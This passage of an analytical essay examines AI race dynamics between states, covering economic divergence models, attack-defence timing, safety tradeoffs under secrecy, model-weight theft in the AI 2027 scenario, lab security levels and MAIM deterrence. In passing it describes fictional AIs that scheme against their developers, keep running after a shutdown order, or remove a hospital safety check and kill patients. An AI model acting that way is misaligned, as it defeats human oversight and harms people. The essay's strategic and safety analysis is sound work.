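A lead might also grow through the economy. Sytsma models two blocs and asks when a head start in AGI becomes a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that the leader's gains widen the gap faster than the trailing bloc can close it. Better AI spreads more widely through the leader's economy, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. The leader's extra income also pays for more hardware and other capital.

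The core of the model tracks two gaps, x in the quality of AI and z in how widely each bloc uses it. Both are logarithms, so zero means parity. After the head start ends, and if hardware is plentiful, they change each year by

Change in x = λₓx + βz

Change in z = ρx + λ_z z

Here β is how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology widens use. The two λs are negative if a gap closes by itself, as rivals imitate and markets fill up. A positive λₓ means that better AI speeds up AI research enough for the quality gap to feed itself, as in an intelligence explosion. The blocs converge if λₓ + λ_z is below zero and

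λₓλ_z > βρ.

In an example that Sytsma calls a scaling wall, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the λs is 0.0625, which is greater than the product of β and ρ, 0.005, so the lead fades. In another example, both λs are −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The product of the λs is then 0.04, which is less than the product of β and ρ, 0.81, so the gap widens, even though AI never improves itself and is no more productive than a human worker.

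If hardware is scarce, it limits how widely the leader can use its AI, and the condition for the gap to widen becomes

βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ),

where λₕ is how fast a hardware gap closes by itself and μ is how strongly extra income feeds investment in hardware. Scarcity can hold a leader back, but a leader rich enough to keep buying hardware can turn it into a barrier against its rival. Slow capital markets delay the divergence without preventing it.

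This second route would need much heavier investment than in 2025. In Sytsma's units, μ is roughly the share of national income spent on AI infrastructure. Global cloud spending in late 2025 was about $410 billion a year, or 0.4% of world output. At that share, with λₓ at −0.15 and λₕ at −0.2, β would have to exceed 7, far above the model's maximum of 1. The $764 billion that the five American companies are forecast to spend in 2026 is about 2.5% of American output, which lowers the required β to just over 1. If spending reached a wartime level of 10% of output, the required β would fall to 0.15.

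Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of different lengths. The table gives results first for capital that adjusts quickly, then for capital that adjusts slowly.

| Head start | Blocs converge | Leader at least 100 times richer within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4%; 23.6% | 45.8%; 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2%; 22.2% | 52.8%; 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6%; 20.0% | 56.6%; 45.6% |
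| 24 months | 21.6%; 20.2% | 62.0%; 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the gap widens slowly, and after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer. Whether a lead lasts depends on the strength of the feedback. A longer head start mainly makes the gap bigger, so extreme dominance becomes more common, but it hardly changes how often the blocs converge.

The percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and in this model a positive λₓ always makes the gap widen. The model is also linear, so catching up never gets easier as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did, the gap would often settle at a very large but finite size.

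Even the fastest cases are slow compared with *AI 2027*. When AI speeds up its own improvement, the leader takes about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, partly because Sytsma assumes that the leader keeps only a quarter of the extra speed from automated research and the rest leaks to its rival. This caps λₓ at about 0.5, at which the quality gap doubles every 17 months. If nothing leaked, the same calculation would give 2.1 and a doubling time of about four months, so secrecy could matter as much as research speed.

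Sytsma cautions that economic dominance need not bring political or military control, and North Korea has held out against a far larger economic advantage.

### Attack, defence and lag

To dominate a rival by force, the leader has to use its advantage before the rival can protect itself. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this contest in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, which is whether the future will have one dominant superintelligence or several. They write about autonomous AI systems that seek power, but the same arithmetic can be applied to states. If the trailing side starts its takeoff later by a lag LT, and the two sides need times AT and DT to prepare an attack and a defence, the leader wins if

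AT < LT + DT.

For example, if the leader needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and the rival needs 50 days to prepare a defence but starts 51 days later, the leader strikes one day before the defence is ready. If a resource shortage makes both preparations take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75. The rival still starts 51 days later, but its defence is ready on day 126, so it survives.

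The formula helps with the dispute over disarming a nuclear power. With a seven-month lag, even the shortest building programme Pimpale envisages, at two years, succeeds only if the rival's countermeasures take more than 17 months. A quieter submarine would take longer, but decoys and netting probably would not. A cyberattack that takes weeks to prepare is more dangerous, because the lag is longer than the preparation time, so even an instant defence would come too late. But in the model the trailing side starts with no defence, whereas a nuclear state already has one.

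Takeoff time does not appear in the formula because it cancels out if both sides' takeoffs take equally long. This seems to contradict the idea that a fast takeoff makes a lead more valuable, but speed can still matter in other ways. A leader that finishes takeoff with a more capable AI may need less time to attack. If the leader's takeoff takes one month and the rival's takes four, the lag effectively grows by three months. A fast takeoff also leaves governments less time to intervene before either side has a superintelligence, an effect the model does not cover.

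Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider a leader that weighs its chances before attacking. Suppose winning is worth 1, leaving the rival alone is worth 0.5, and a failed attack that brings retaliation is worth −4. The leader attacks only if it is more than 90% sure of success. If a failed attack left it no worse off than leaving the rival alone, any chance of winning would be enough. A nuclear deterrent can therefore protect the trailing power even when the leader would probably win.

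### Small, middling and large leads

A small lead encourages developers to take risks with safety. In the AI Futures Project's variant, two American companies are one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, and each believes slowing down would let its domestic rivals win. One of them, NeuroMorph, releases an AI that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The company then increases the share of its computing power devoted to safety, but only from 4% to 9%, and deploys its next model without being sure the problem is gone.

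But close rivals can also make stopping easier. In the variant, when the US government shuts down OpenBrain's misaligned Agent-4, it still has a nearly comparable model from another company, Elaris Labs, and moves most of OpenBrain's computing power there. The United States falls behind China anyway, mainly because China has secretly acquired Agent-4 (theft has its own section).

A middling lead is more dangerous if the trailing power can see it growing, because that power decides whether to attack based on the gap it expects rather than the current one. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China considers war in December 2027, when the two countries' systems are about equally capable. China fears OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in computing power, which will soon produce a lead that China cannot close. By February, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and China is making vague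 threats of nuclear war.

A large lead lets its holder slow down for safety without losing first place, accept limits in a deal, or try to dominate. In the race model, a large enough gap lets the leader pause no matter what its rival does. But the leader may still choose to race, as the President does in the slowdown ending.

### What a spent lead buys

A leader that stops while its rival continues at the leader's earlier pace loses a month of lead every month. If the leader instead slows to half that pace, a two-month lead lasts four months. OpenBrain's slowdown roughly fits this arithmetic. In October 2027 the company replaces Agent-4, which could multiply research speed by 70, with Safer-1, which multiplies it by 20, and its two-month lead is gone by December.

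The value of those months for safety depends on who does the research. If humans do it, a two-month lead gives them the same very short time to understand a new kind of mind at any takeoff speed. In *AI 2027*, AI systems do most of the intellectual work, while hundreds of human researchers read and debate the results. *AI 2027* says the humans alone would have needed many years. On that assumption, a faster takeoff makes each month of lead worth more for safety as well as for capability, provided the researchers can trust systems they have not yet made safe.

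OpenBrain can also recover its lead after the delay because taking over its American rivals' computing power raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has about 10%. If the two sides had had equal computing power, the slowdown would probably have left neither ahead, and the United States would have had more reason to accept a deal. A government deciding whether to pause should therefore consider its share of computing power as well as how many months ahead it is.

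### The time left for a strike or a treaty

In the attack condition, f × r × L > K, a faster takeoff raises r, the chance that the leader will dominate, for the same lead. But it also lowers f, the chance that an attack works, because the trailing power has less time to find its targets, decide and attack.

Some invented values show the effect, again with L = 1 and K = 0.3. In a slow takeoff, r might be 0.3 and f 0.6, so the left side is 0.18 and the trailing power does not attack. At a medium speed, r might be 0.8 and f 0.5, so the left side is 0.40 and the trailing power attacks. In a very fast takeoff, r might be 0.95 but f only 0.1, which gives about 0.10 and no attack. With these values, war is most likely at medium speeds, while a very fast takeoff tends to end in dominance or loss of control. This holds only if the trailing power waits for the takeoff to begin. A government that expected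 a very fast takeoff would have to attack beforehand, based on a prediction that could be wrong.

A treaty needs even more time than a strike, because both sides have to agree and then check that the other is complying. In *AI 2027*, the White House grasps the situation in August 2027, four months before superintelligence in the race ending, and American diplomats begin to consider what an arms control treaty might look like. In the AI Futures Project's variant, Washington first seriously considers a joint pause with China in late October, when the technology to verify one is not yet mature. Within weeks, Washington finds that it has fallen behind. If events moved five times faster, governments would have less than a month from first alarm to superintelligence, and only a treaty prepared in advance could work.

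Waiting also makes it harder for the trailing bloc to limit the leader's advantage in slower races. Sytsma tests what happens if the trailing bloc acts once the leader is five times richer, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its build-up of hardware. Without self-improving AI, strong measures prevent a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 93% of cases, although this group contains only 82 simulations. With self-improving AI, strong measures prevent the gap in 12% of cases and otherwise delay it by little more than a year. Acting well before the leader is five times richer raises the 12% to about 25%.

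A slow takeoff gives diplomats time to negotiate but weakens the leader's position, because rivals can catch up during the talks. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, models still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026, and by 2027 progress has shifted to small, cheap models that run locally. Europe gains ground by building on open-source AI. A seven-month lead would be worth little in that world, so neither side would have much reason to fight over it, and the leader would have little to offer in a deal.

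## What changes if rivals cannot see the lead?

A scenario writer can state that the leader is two months ahead, but a real government would have to estimate the lead from partial evidence. It could misjudge what its rival's AI can do, what the rival intends to do with it, or when the advantage will become decisive.

Rivals may be able to see a leader's capability but not its intention. Patell and Guest analyse a game in which both states know that the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage, but only the leader knows whether it would use that advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. The trailing power sees a signal from the leader and then decides whether to attack first. In the attack condition, f × r × L > K, r depends partly on the leader's intention. If the leader has an 80% chance of gaining the advantage, and f = 0.5, L = 1 and K = 0.3 as before, the trailing power attacks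 only if it thinks the leader is more than 75% likely to exploit the advantage. A convincing sign of restraint could therefore prevent war even if everyone could see the lead.

The decisive moment is harder to identify, because the leader may not know it either. A trailing power could know a lot about the leader's models without knowing which month will be its last chance to act. Because of this uncertainty, any plan to deter a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage would need a threshold for carrying out the threat.

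### When knowledge makes a race less safe

Knowing a rival's capability can make an accident more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

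A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it corresponds to the winner's advantage, W. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, ability matters more than recklessness, because dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score.

The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. It sounds odd that a team might not know its own capability, but Armstrong and colleagues think AI research is close to this condition, because groups know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

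| μ | e | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the stronger team leads by Δ and chooses safety s. The weaker team can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ, which gives its own AI a probability of success of about s − Δ. Letting the stronger team win is worth (1 − e)s to the weaker team, so overtaking is better for it only if s is above Δ/e. The stronger team therefore cuts its safety to Δ/e to stay ahead. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a gap of 1 or more, it can take every precaution.

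A strong team that knows only its own capability can assume it is probably ahead, so it takes more care. A weak team gambles, but it wins only if its rival is weak too. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls below the chance that they are similar in strength, which is why full knowledge is more dangerous in most rows of the table. The exception is at μ = 1 and e = 0.5, where enmity is moderate and recklessness counts for a lot. In that case, a team that can see it is well behind has little reason to gamble.

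### How luck changes the result

The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is what they call decisiveness. This is a different matter from whether superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. It measures how reliably the better performer wins. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and near certainty at m = 100.

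In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. When luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners, and two states that can see they are level restore their precautions faster than two that cannot see each other.

The σ in Roussel and colleagues' race model is the inverse of m. Their example uses σ = 0.1, so m is 10 and secrecy would be safer. Doubling σ lowers m to 5, and openness would then be safer. The comparison is rough because the value of m at which the safer choice changes depends on the other values, but it suggests that advice about disclosure could depend on how predictable AI research is.

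Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work accurately. If AI follows this pattern, openness would reduce the risk of an accident early in the race and increase it near the end.

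Their account of the missile race of the 1950s is less convincing as evidence about safety. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode supports the claim that a weak state can provoke its rival by hiding its weakness, but it shows the rival building more weapons, which is different from skipping safety checks.

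### When secrecy leads to war

Neither of these race models lets a state attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) includes that option and takes a more favourable view of openness. In its model, a state chooses whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If the investment might go undetected, the state is tempted to complete it in secret and present its rival with the result. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

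In a simplified illustration of the attack condition, with f = 0.5, L = 1 and K = 0.3, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of a secret programme is above 60%, assuming that any such programme would succeed unless stopped. If the trailing power never attacked, the leader would always build, but the trailing power would then have reason to attack. As long as building is not worthwhile for a leader that is certain to be attacked, the stable result is a mixture in which the leader builds 60% of the time and the trailing power sometimes attacks. Four in ten attacks would then hit a state that had no secret programme. If f rose to 0.75, the threshold for attacking would fall to 40%, and six in ten attacks would be mistaken.

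This weakens the idea that a leader in Amadori and colleagues' race could rule out a deliberate attack by completely concealing its programme. Concealment works only if the trailing power doesn't suspect that the leader is hiding one.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds the passage of time. In its model, one state watches another's nuclear programme imperfectly and, if they have no deal, waits until success seems imminent before attacking. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watcher finds out, so the model produces surprise breakthroughs, crises over suspected progress and possibly "mistaken" wars. Bas and Coe find that real programmes' progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most encounters between states seeking nuclear weapons and their potential attackers. Their account is therefore better supported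 than any model of an AI race, although uranium plants may be easier to interpret than data centres. They also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a more hopeful model. States in it must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, whereas most models of preventive war assume that states foresee them. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's result, because doubt can move r in either direction. Uncertainty may keep a trailing power from attacking when it would attack if it knew the truth, or may make it suspicious enough to attack when the truth would have kept it calm.

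The race models and the war models give different results on secrecy mainly because the first measure the risk of losing control of AI and the second measure the risk of war. In a close race near its end, hiding capabilities could lower the risk of losing control, because both sides would be more careful with their own AI, but raise the risk of war, because each would be more afraid of the other's.

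### An ambiguous signal and a false alarm

Suppose a trailing power thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is near a breakthrough. The leader has a 90% chance of going on to dominate if it is near one, and a 30% chance if it is not. The overall chance that the leader dominates, r, is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. With the same f, L and K, the left side of the attack condition is 0.24, so the trailing power does not attack.

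Then the leader's main laboratory stops releasing models, while its largest data centre keeps running at full power. Intelligence analysts think this would happen with 60% probability if a breakthrough were near and 20% if it were not, since the laboratory might just be delaying a disappointing product. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the new chance of a breakthrough:

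(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56.

This raises r to 0.64 and the left side to 0.32. The trailing power now attacks, although there is a 44% chance that no breakthrough is near. In 100 such situations, the signal would appear 32 times, and 14 of those would be false alarms. In another 12, a breakthrough would be near but the signal would not appear.

Suppose this is a false alarm. The new model has failed its tests, and the data centre is serving customers. A week later, the trailing power obtains records of customer traffic that are three times as likely if no breakthrough is near as if one is. Its estimate that a breakthrough is near falls back to 30%. It no longer has a reason to attack, but it would already be at war if it had acted on the first signal.

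The outcome also depends on what the government believed beforehand. If its initial estimate had been 20%, the same signal would have raised it to only 43%, and the left side would be 0.28.

Better intelligence can lead to more attacks. If the signal appeared in 30% of cases where the leader was not near a breakthrough, the trailing power would not trust it enough to attack, because the left side would reach only 0.29. If that false-alarm rate fell to 20%, the trailing power would attack in 32 of 100 situations, up from none. At 10%, mistaken attacks would fall from 14 to 7, but the 18 attacks on leaders that really were near a breakthrough would remain.

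### What can a rival observe?

Data-centre construction and chip purchases are the easiest parts of an AI programme to watch. Sarah Kreps's essay in Kreps and colleagues lists computing footprints, energy use, published evaluations and disclosures about models as signs that outsiders could follow. These signs show roughly how much AI a country could train or run, but a rival that had counted every chip would still have to guess how good the country's algorithms were.

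Code is easy to copy and conceal, and the models a company releases reveal its capabilities only after a delay. Miles Brundage, in another essay in the same collection, writes that companies sometimes held back models for many months around 2023, but by 2025 were allowing only days or weeks for outside testing. With shorter delays, releases more closely reflect a company's current capabilities, though companies have shortened them partly by rushing safety work.

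Even a government with full access to a model might misjudge it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could study the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. One might also be weaker than it thought because the other had secretly penetrated its networks.

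Visible buildings with unknown models inside are a bad combination, because a trailing power knows where to strike but not whether it needs to. If it did not know which data centres mattered, f might fall from 0.5 to 0.4, which would lower the left side after the alarm from 0.32 to 0.26 and prevent an attack. Treaty inspectors would also struggle to judge what a building's computers were doing.

### Is the period before AGI the most dangerous?

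Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and frightens others, who cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a faster, more open race to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one. AGI might then help prevent wars by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or how a crisis could escalate.

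Kreps's argument needs both speed and openness, but a race may not provide both. Brundage thinks the speed of competition is dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners. Kreps accepts that openness involves a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. She proposes small, verifiable steps, and assumes that governments can see test results and the scale of training without seeing code. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that even this much openness could make rivals less careful if it showed that they were nearly level late in the race.

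Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period would be short anyway, and governments would gain little by hurrying.

A more basic objection is that clarity prevents only wars that begin with a misunderstanding. An open race might reassure a frightened rival if superintelligence would not be decisive, but it could confirm the rival's fears if superintelligence would be. In the example, learning for certain that the breakthrough was near would raise r from 0.64 to 0.9 and strengthen the case for attack. Kreps largely avoids this problem by treating AGI as a tool for prediction and planning rather than a weapon that lets its owner dominate.

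The ambiguity might continue even after AGI arrived. If takeoff followed, each side would have to judge how far the other had got towards superintelligence, and its estimates would go out of date in weeks. The traffic records that exposed the false alarm took a week to obtain, and in a fast takeoff a government might not believe it could wait that long.

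## Can theft close the gap?

A trailing power that cannot build a comparable AI in time can try to steal one. Four kinds of spying matter in an AI race, and each gives the thief something different.

Whoever steals a model's weights can, with suitable chips, run copies of the model and train them further without paying for the original training run. But they don't get the developer's next model.

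Stealing algorithmic secrets means learning how the developer built its model. That knowledge can help the thief train many later models, but the thief still needs its own chips, data and engineers.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A thief can collect those outputs through a customer account, without breaking in, but the copy has only some of the original's abilities. Distillation also works only on models the thief can query, and OpenBrain, the American company in *AI 2027*, keeps its best models for internal use.

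Spies can also find out how far ahead a rival is. This helps a government decide whether to hurry, negotiate or attack, although it doesn't improve the government's own AI. In the story, the United States catches China's last spy in OpenBrain in August 2027, after the spy has passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Beijing then has much less information with which to estimate the gap.

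### The theft of Agent-2

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and Chinese intelligence has to decide when to steal a model. Its hackers think they may be able to do it only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. A later model would be more useful, but by then security might be too tight to steal it. China waits until February 2027 and steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of algorithmic research.

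In *AI 2027*, the attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers and extract the encryption keys. The model is a file of about 3 terabytes, and they copy about 4% of it from each server, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in traffic. The operation takes less than two hours, and an AI system that monitors traffic raises the alarm too late to stop it.

The President has just decided against nationalising OpenBrain, and the theft does not change his mind, but the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. It also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

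OpenBrain closes most of its data centres' outside connections but keeps the links between the centres that train its models, because restricting those would slow research too much. By May, stealing Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months, which implies that a thief could copy out at most about 1.3 megabytes a second. At that speed, a kilobyte of notes on a new algorithm would take less than a thousandth of a second to steal.

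DeepCent first uses Agent-2 to get more out of China's mixed and mostly inferior chips. Within about a month, it uses them almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. By August it is two months behind instead of six. But it has half of OpenBrain's computing power, moves at about half the pace, and will have to train its own models from now on. Some officials in Beijing want to try another theft, perhaps by getting people into a data centre, while others want to act against Taiwan.

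The two-month gap then becomes the main argument against stopping Agent-4. In September, OpenBrain's leaders are interested in the safety team's proposal to shelve it, but they fear handing the lead to China. The committee hears the same argument in October, before it votes.

### The same story without the theft

If OpenBrain had stopped the theft and nothing else had changed, DeepCent would have been about six months behind in February 2027, with less computing power and a weaker AI to help with its research. By October it would probably have been at least as far behind, unless its remaining spies had passed on enough secrets to offset these disadvantages.

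A six-month lead would have made it much easier for the United States to slow down and stay ahead. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain needs about three months to build an aligned model roughly as capable as the Agent-4 of October. Even if all American progress had stopped for those three months, half of the lead would have remained. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, so a slowdown would have required two members to change their votes. They might still have voted to continue, because OpenBrain also worries about its American competitors, which are only about six months behind in July.

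After a slowdown, the United States would still have been ahead in December, when the two countries are level in the story. American dominance would probably have come sooner, but China would have had more reason to prevent it by force. In the first example of the attack condition, the trailing power attacks if r, the chance that the leader will dominate, is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. If the theft lowered r from 0.8 to 0.5, it would prevent a Chinese attack.

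The race ending would change less if China had stolen nothing. Humans lose control in that branch because Agent-4 is misaligned, and it would have been just as misaligned without the theft. The only difference is that its successor would have bargained with a weaker Chinese AI.

The AI Futures Project uses the same theft in its later variant, where China takes Agent-2 and DeepCent is again more than six months behind. Since both stories come from the same group, the second adds little evidence that such a theft is likely.

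### Does theft rule out dominance?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that theft makes a decisive advantage less likely for anyone. Their argument has four steps:

- The leader may need a large capability gap to dominate.
- Laboratories cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing a model, and no quick fix would change that within a few months.
- A rival that steals the leader's model catches up, if it has the skill to use and improve it.
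- The rival can do this whenever it falls behind, so the leader is unlikely to get far enough ahead.

They add that catching up may be easier than leading anyway. If each extra unit of computing power and data brings a smaller improvement, the leader has to work harder for every advance. A follower can also distil the leader's models, which means training its own models on their outputs. They don't regard any of this as conclusive.

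How far behind the rival can be and still be safe depends on how quickly each side can prepare. In the earlier example, where the attack takes 100 days to prepare and the defence takes 50, a theft that cut the rival's lag from six months to two would not save it.

The fourth step is the weakest because a stolen model stays fixed while the leader keeps improving its own. If capability doubles every month, a thief that takes a month to get the model running will have half the leader's capability by then. To stay close, the thief would have to keep stealing, and each theft the leader detects makes the next one harder. In *AI 2027*, China gets only one model this way.

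Security might also improve faster than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect. They accept that AI could help developers find and fix weaknesses, and that nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

### Equal models, unequal computing power

A country that steals a model also needs chips. Before AI automates research, talented people can partly make up for a shortage of chips. In *AI 2027*, AI systems do all the AI research on both sides by December 2027. Two countries with the same model then have equally good researchers, but the one with more chips can run more of them and test more of their ideas.

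Suppose a thief catches up with the leader but has one fifth of its computing power, the ratio in the slowdown ending. The more research speed depends on computing power, the faster the leader pulls ahead again. The table assumes each side then advances at a steady pace.

| Thief's research speed, compared with the leader's | Gap after six months | Time until the leader is six months ahead again |
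|---|---|---|
| 20% (proportional to computing power) | 4.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 45% (proportional to its square root) | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| 75% | 1.5 months | 24 months |

*AI 2027* supports both the top and bottom rows. In August 2027, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power and progresses about twice as fast, mainly because of it. In February 2028, it has five times as much, but its research multiplier is only a third higher, at 200 against 150. Theft gains the trailing power a few months if the first relationship holds, but if the second holds, it gains a couple of years, which may be longer than the rest of the takeoff.

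A shortage of chips could also slow the thief's preparations for defence. If the rival in the earlier example needed 100 days instead of 50, it would lose even if it started only one day behind. A nuclear state is less exposed because it already has a deterrent.

Theft therefore makes dominance harder but does not rule it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is most convincing for a slow takeoff between countries with similar numbers of chips, and much less convincing for a fast takeoff in which the leader has most of the world's computing power.

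### How secure are the laboratories?

The usual yardstick comes from RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, summarises them as follows:

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
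| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | State-backed groups on a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Dean counts a laboratory as reaching a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating a two-month attempt to steal its model weights by the kind of attacker that level describes. He judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, partly because he assumed that around 1,000 employees could work with the weights. He thought Google might be at level 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise put AI companies at levels 2 to 3. Dean expects moving from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months, even if the government made it a top priority. His polls at AI security workshops found strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, though attendees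 may worry more than other specialists.

Outsiders made these judgements in 2024 and 2025 without testing the laboratories' security, which may have improved since. The judgements still make a theft like the one in the story plausible, because China would be a level 5 attacker.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights. A later RAND report extends the five levels to them and explains that a laboratory can keep weights in one secure place, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of important ideas a month with 2 terabytes of weights. He calls this a millionfold difference, but his figures give a ratio of about two billion. He thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get valuable secrets in 2024.

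A leak can remain likely even when far fewer people know the secrets. Dean expects about 2,000 employees of the leading American company to have access to them in 2026, and about 200 in 2027, once AI does more of the research. He assumes that up to 1% of such employees are leaking to the other side. If each of the 200 independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. With 100 people, it is 63%.

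The evidence on distillation is weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to recent accusations that a developer distilled a competitor's model through ordinary paid access. These are hard to assess because the accuser has a commercial interest and the accused developer's model may have improved for other reasons. Level 5 security would not stop distillation while the company kept selling access to the model.

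### When a smaller gap is more dangerous

Theft can make a leader less willing to pause. In an example from Roussel and colleagues' race model, a theft that cut the capability gap from 0.2 to 0.1 would end the leader's restraint without giving the two sides any basis for trust. This is close to what happens in *AI 2027*. A theft that closed the gap completely could make a mutual pause possible in Roussel and colleagues' model. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the fewest precautions when they know they are equally capable.

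Better security protects the lead that gives the leading power room to pause, but it also takes away the trailing power's most peaceful way of catching up. If Beijing had been counting on stealing the next model and realised it no longer could, its estimate of r might jump from 0.5 back to 0.8. An attack would then become worthwhile unless Washington offered a credible concession.

The thief also gets any flaws in the model. *AI 2027* rates Agent-2 as "mostly aligned", so the theft of February 2027 does not spread a hostile AI. A theft in September could have given China Agent-4, which schemes against its developers. In the AI Futures Project's variant, China secretly acquires Agent-4, and the Chinese copy keeps running after the US decides to shut Agent-4 down.

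Even a fairly safe stolen model can lead to a dangerous successor, because the thief gains speed but not the leader's safety expertise. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4. The company has fewer alignment specialists than OpenBrain had in August and cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that convinces everyone in the room.

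## Could the trailing power stop the leader by sabotage or attack?

A trailing power that can neither build nor steal a comparable AI could try to stop the leader from finishing one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that this would be relatively easy. They reason that a state trying to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state would dare to try. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

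*Superintelligence Strategy* pairs mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with two other policies, keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands and staying competitive. Michael Mazarr of RAND, who criticises MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls deterrence the "linchpin" of the strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the rival has a motive to act whether or not the leader can control its AI. If the leader keeps control, the rival may lose its independence, and if the leader loses control, both countries are in danger.

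### Why a standoff and not a war?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks the attacks MAIM covers by severity: cyberattacks, covert sabotage, assassinations, conventional missile strikes and, at the top, nuclear weapons. China, which he treats as the trailing power, would probably start with the least severe, leaving time to negotiate before an open war. The United States would see that racing no longer led to dominance, and China would accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

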